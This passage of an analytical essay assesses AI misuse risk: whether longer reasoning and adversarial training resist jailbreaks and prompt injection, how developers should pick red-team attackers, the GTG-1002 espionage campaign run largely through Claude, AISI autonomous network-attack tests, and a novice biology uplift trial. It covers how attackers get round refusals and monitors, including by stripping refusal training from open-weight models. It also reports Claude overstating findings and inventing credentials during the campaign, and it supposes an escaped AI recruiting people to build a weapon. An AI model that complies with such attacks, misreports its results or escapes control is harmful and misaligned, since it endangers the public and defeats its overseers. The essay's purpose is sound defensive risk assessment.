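Ball and colleagues object that if a filter is as powerful as the model, someone has to make sure the filter is safe too. This objection matters most when the developer distrusts its own model, and less for misuse by people, where the model can be reasonably trustworthy and the danger comes from the customer.

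### Reasoning time as a defence

Defenders can also use more computing by letting the model reason for longer. OpenAI researchers tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025). They varied how much the models reasoned and did not train them against the attacks. On tasks with clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring planted instructions, the attacker's success often fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

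But on misuse requests, an automated attacker allowed up to 25 tries usually succeeded within a few, no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. Much of the information that helps someone do harm also has ordinary uses, and the model's policy may allow it when the request shows no bad intent. More reasoning helps a model apply its policy correctly, but it can't help much to prevent harmful answers that the policy permits.

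Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being flagged, someone who makes 11 attempts has a 43% chance of being flagged at least once, and 23 attempts raise that to 69%. This is a useful gain, but each average came from only 20 successful prompts, and the test wasn't specific to weapons, since its subjects included erotic content and self-harm.

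Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that smaller open models also benefit from reasoning longer, but that the effect reverses if the attacker can see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when models are already robust, so it can't replace safety training. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) argues that deep reasoning can itself weaken a model's safeguards.

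By July 2026 OpenAI was crediting its largest gains to training against automated attackers. It used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it start refusing legitimate requests.

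The 0.05% is a good result, but the model had trained against that attacker, and a different one might do better. Prompt injection also has a clearer rule than misuse, since an agent should never obey a stranger's instructions to upload its user's files, whereas a biology question can be acceptable from one customer and dangerous from another. Progress on prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that the same training would stop a patient attacker whose questions each look reasonable.

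### Choosing the attackers and dating the result

A developer should test its safeguards against several attackers, all with the same limits on queries and accounts and with its normal bans in force:

1. Experienced red-teamers working without a model. Their results show how much protection the safeguards give against unaided people, and allow comparison with earlier tests.
2. The same red-teamers with the best unrestricted model that the attacker in the threat model could run.
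3. That model working alone, with as much computing as the attacker could afford.
4. A smaller model trained specifically to attack, if the attacker's budget would cover the training.

The developer should base its claim on whichever attacker does best. It should also check that the testers can find weaknesses, for example by giving them an older model with known ones. If they fail on that model too, their failure on the new model is little evidence that it is secure.

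A passing result should expire when attackers could have better resources than the testers had. This can happen when a stronger open-weight model is released, when someone finds a new jailbreak for a strong commercial model, or when computing becomes much cheaper, because the same budget then buys a longer search. The developer also has to repeat the test when it changes the model or its monitors.

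If the developer tests only with open-weight models, it will be reacting to each release. It can look further ahead by using its own best model, with the safeguards off, as the attacker. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, this attacker approximates what outsiders will have in four to seven months. The developer might reasonably rely on a passing result for about four months, the short end of that range. It should shorten that period if a better attacker appears sooner, since someone could train an open-weight model to be good at attacking before its general ability catches up.

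## Judging what the human contributes once the model complies

An attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to use the model's answers to cause harm. How hard that is depends on how good the answers are and how much of the work is left to a person.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* and found that it could cut a model's accuracy by as much as 92%. The loss has since shrunk as models have improved. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6. A developer therefore can't count on a jailbreak to spoil the answers. Once the model complies, the main limits on harm are obstacles outside the model and the attacker's own abilities.

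### What the attacker still has to supply

| What the person supplies | How it limits the harm | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Few people want to cause mass harm | Nothing the model does for one attacker, though it might persuade more people to try |
| The requests | The person has to know what to ask for and notice what is missing | A model that can plan the whole project from a stated goal |
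| Judgement of the answers | One wrong answer can waste months of work | A model that is rarely wrong, or a quick test of whether an answer works |
| Physical work | It takes time and manual skill, and other people may notice it | Contractors or laboratory machines that follow instructions |
| Money and access | The person needs equipment, materials, accounts or a way into a network | Cheaper models, theft, or sellers who don't check their customers |

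Which of these human contributions matters most depends on whether the model supplies a few answers, long-term advice, cheap labour or a whole operation. Better models help directly with the requests and the judgement but much less with the physical work, and they don't supply the aim.

A rare aim becomes more dangerous when the other requirements for an attack disappear. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm and one in a thousand of those people has the skill. A country of 100 million people would then have 100 people with the aim, but on average only 0.1 who also had the skill. If a model supplied the skill, the number of capable attackers would rise a thousandfold without any change in people's motives.

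Greenblatt doubted that AI would make catastrophic bioterrorism much more likely. He thought the need for physical trial and error might still stop most attempts, and that few reasonably competent people want to kill on that scale. He acknowledged that many people who knew more about the subject disagreed with him.

### How the human share limits the speed-up

Suppose people have to do a share f of the work, measured by how long the work took without the model, and the model does the rest s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

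speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/f. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share people must do | Speed-up if the model is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the model is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

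When people do half of the work, a faster model makes almost no difference. When they do 1%, its speed matters a great deal.

If a person has to check the model's work, the checking adds to f. An attacker who already does 10% of the work and spends another 5% of the original time on checking can speed up by at most 6.7 times instead of 10. The same limit applies to someone who handles several projects at once, so a person who has to do 10% of each project can keep up with at most ten.

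The formula compares the attacker with people who could have done the whole job by hand. It is of little use for a beginner who would never have finished, because there is no manual completion time to compare with. The test for a beginner is whether they can do the remaining human part at all.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state was behind it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

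People chose the targets, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic, each campaign needed a human decision at perhaps four to six critical points, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. If all 30 targets had reached the last stage, people would have made 120 to 180 of these decisions. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

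If people did 10 to 20% of the work, automation could have made it at most five to ten times faster. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that this sort of work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That matches the upper end of the range if one operator replaced the team, but both estimates come from Anthropic, so neither confirms the other.

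The 10 to 20% may also be the wrong number to put into the formula. It is Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the work done with AI, whereas f is the human time divided by the time the whole job would have taken without AI. Anthropic gives times for two examples. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time. If a person would have taken as long as the AI to do its part, using the AI reduced the operators' labour on these stages by a factor of about 7 to 120, and by more if a person would have been slower.

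But those examples leave out the software the group had to build before the campaign, which gave Claude its tasks and passed results from one stage to the next. Klein called building it the most human-intensive part of the operation. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it probably missed some of that work.

An attacker pays for such software once and can use it on many targets. If it takes F hours to build, each target takes H hours by hand, and each target takes h hours of human work with the software, then the labour saved over K targets is

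saving = K × H / (F + K × h)

Suppose F is 500 hours, H is 100 and h is 10 (invented figures). For a single target, using the software takes the group about five times as much labour as working by hand. It starts to save labour at the sixth target. Over 30 targets it cuts labour by a factor of 3.75, and the reduction approaches the limit of ten only over hundreds of targets. A group that gets the software from someone else has a nearly tenfold reduction from the first target. GTG-1002 relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so other groups could probably build something similar.

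The group's working hours also suggest that people limited the campaign's pace. CyberScoop reports that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. That is about 45 of the 168 hours in a week. Software can run all night, but it can't move to a stage that needs approval until someone approves it.

Some of those approvals were probably a choice, since a state has reasons to control which networks its hackers enter and what they take. Criminals who care less about being noticed could let the AI continue and accept more failures, which would reduce the share of the work done by humans. Other checks were harder to avoid because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

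Outside experts questioned how much the AI had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the methods were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical evidence for others to check. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such evidence privately. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, since the company was likely to detect it, and suspected the group wanted to be seen. If so, the campaign may be a poor guide to how most attackers would use AI.

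Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks the AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. Hackers automated some of their work long before language models. If ordinary tools had already reduced the human share to 50%, then cutting it to 10% would reduce human work by a factor of five, not ten. The campaign is good evidence that attackers can hand most steps to a model, but weak evidence of how much they gain by it.

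### A network attack with no one in the loop

AISI has tested what a model can do when nobody reviews its work between steps, using the 32-step simulated attack that Kimi K3 later completed once. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 3 of 10.

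Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement well. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7 to 65% for the earlier result and 26 to 88% for the later one, so the difference could be due to chance. But even one finished run shows that a model can complete all 32 steps without human help. People still set the goal, gave the model access to the network and paid for the computing.

Small gains in reliability at each step greatly reduce how often a model needs human help. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finishes 30% of runs would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes 60% would succeed 98.4% of the time. An expert who stepped in whenever the model got stuck would do so about 1.2 times per run with the first model and 0.5 times with the second. More computing can also replace some human help. AISI let the models read and write up to 100 million tokens (short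 pieces of text) per run, and performance was still improving at that limit.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with access to it, no defenders were watching, and AISI didn't penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. A model that finishes 60% of runs in the simulation has an 84% chance of finishing at least one of two, but in a real company a failed first attempt could alert the defenders and ruin the second. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

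### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model a way of producing viruses. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The trial therefore comes close to showing what a novice can do once the model complies.

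The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which 4 of the 77 people in the group with models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the group without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes a modest reduction, no effect and more than a doubling.

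Other results also suggest some benefit. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the trial. That is within the hundreds to thousands of queries that Greenblatt assumed for a biological weapon. For most of these novices, 900 answers from an unblocked model weren't enough. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

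A real attacker would face problems that the trial left out. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. They also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But an attacker might have years instead of eight weeks, some training, a knowledgeable friend and a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

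The trial can't be compared fairly with AISI's tests, because it used models from mid-2025 and no model finished AISI's simulated attack until April 2026. Models may be able to replace people at a computer but not in a laboratory, as the two sets of results might suggest. Only a similar trial with current models could show how much of the difference is due to the physical work and how much to the age of the models.

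### Checking an answer from a better expert

Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices gained so little partly because they couldn't tell the models' wrong answers from the right ones. The models often got materials and designs wrong. People using them submitted their first orders for materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

Suppose the model's answers are right with probability q. The person recognises a share v of the wrong ones and asks again each time until an answer seems acceptable. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

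q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − v))

The last column of the table shows the chance that a project needing 20 answers gets all of them right. The figures are invented and rest on the assumptions that errors are independent, that any error ruins the project, and that the person never rejects a right answer.

| Model's answers that are right | Wrong answers the person recognises | Accepted answers that are right | All 20 right |
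|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 90% | 12% |
| 90% | half | 95% | 34% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 80% |
| 99% | none | 99% | 82% |

With the weaker model, an expert's judgement raises the chance of success from 12% to 80%. With the better model, a beginner who checks nothing does slightly better than the expert did with the weaker one. Lack of judgement therefore strongly limits attackers while models make frequent mistakes, but this limit can disappear quickly as models improve, even if attackers learn nothing.

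The same ignorance would let a developer leave an important detail out of an answer without the attacker noticing, whereas an attacker who is refused knows what is missing and can look for it elsewhere. But honest users would get some of these incomplete answers too, and might act on them in a hospital or a laboratory. Attackers could also check answers by comparing models. If two models are each right 90% of the time, make independent errors, and give the same wrong answer in one in ten of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 99.9% of the time. Real models share many of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that, but comparing them takes no expertise.

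Even researchers have trouble judging the quality of harmful answers. Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreaks on mathematics and multiple-choice questions partly because evaluating instructions for a weapon takes considerable expertise.

In studies of ordinary work, adding a person to an AI that was better at the task tended to make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, the combination did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. It did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

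Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding human judgment lowered the AI's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, people alone 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

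An attacker who knows less than the model might therefore do better by following its advice than by overriding it. But bad judgement wouldn't remove the uplift, since people working with AI still did 0.64 better on average than people alone. These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. They also exclude tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, which may include some of the most dangerous ones.

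People may be able to learn when to trust a model if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind those experiments and found that only 10 gave participants such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did about 0.3 better, although the uncertainty range includes no benefit. No study in the set varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

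If feedback is what matters, human judgement will stop limiting computer crime before it stops limiting weapons work. A break-in usually works or fails at once, but someone growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake, and someone building a weapon may never be able to test the finished product safely. Some mistakes in computer crime are hard to test for, though. Claude also presented public information to the GTG-1002 hackers as important discoveries, and it takes someone who knows the subject to notice that.

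### Who supplies the competence

In his exchange with O'Gara, Greenblatt argued that misuse needs a capable person to ask the model for the right things, solve the problems it can't solve, and word the requests so that nobody notices. He contrasted this with an AI that had escaped human control, which could spend months raising money, recruiting followers and training them to build a weapon, with all of the competence coming from the AI. He didn't expect models to do everything for a human attacker until AI had made human labour obsolete, because they would still have basic safeguards.

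The trial by Hong and colleagues supports him, and so does the effort that skilled people put into GTG-1002. The weakness in his argument is that an AI able to run such a project for its own purposes could presumably also run it for a person who asked. The attacker would then need only the aim and a model that complies, and wouldn't have to know which questions to ask, because the model would work that out and provide the next steps.

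The remaining barriers would be the model's refusals and controls outside it, such as suppliers who check their customers, companies that defend their networks, and the police. Refusals could still be a serious barrier, because a model that runs a project for months has many chances to detect the misuse and stop, and monitors have many chances to flag it. But an attacker who has an equally capable open-weight model, with its refusal training removed, faces neither refusals nor monitoring.

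A model with better judgement than any human expert would also attract states, which might spend heavily to get past its safeguards. Greenblatt accepted that a few answers from such a system could be dangerous. He thought the most likely case before AI transforms the world was an AI system specialised in biology that does most of the design work itself, and he suggested having a person screen every request to it.

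In computer security, models have begun to supply skill that the human used to need. Anthropic staff without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview, though they were engineers, and Anthropic had given them the model and a suitable place to run it. Nobody has published comparable evidence of a beginner completing a difficult biological project because a model directed the work.

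The clearest sign that a model is supplying the competence would be that the attacker's own ability no longer predicts success. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, ability still seemed to matter. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the effect was about as large with models (odds ratio 1.84) as without them (1.95), although the figure with models could be due to chance. If the models had been supplying the competence, the odds ratio with models should have been much closer to 1.

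A trial to detect the change would need three groups, all using the same compliant model. Experts would direct it in the first group and novices in the second. In the third, novices would state the goal and do only what the model told them. If the third group did as well as the experts, skill would no longer be limiting the attack. The equivalent test on a simulated network would compare the model alone with the model helped by an expert, against active defenders in both cases.

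Such a trial would need about 250 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a baseline of 6.6%, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks would require fewer people but would be less realistic. Computer attacks are much cheaper to test because researchers can rerun a simulation hundreds of times, so the change will probably show up there first. A developer that sees it there should stop relying on attackers' lack of skill in its threat model for computer crime, but it would need separate evidence before doing the same for biology.
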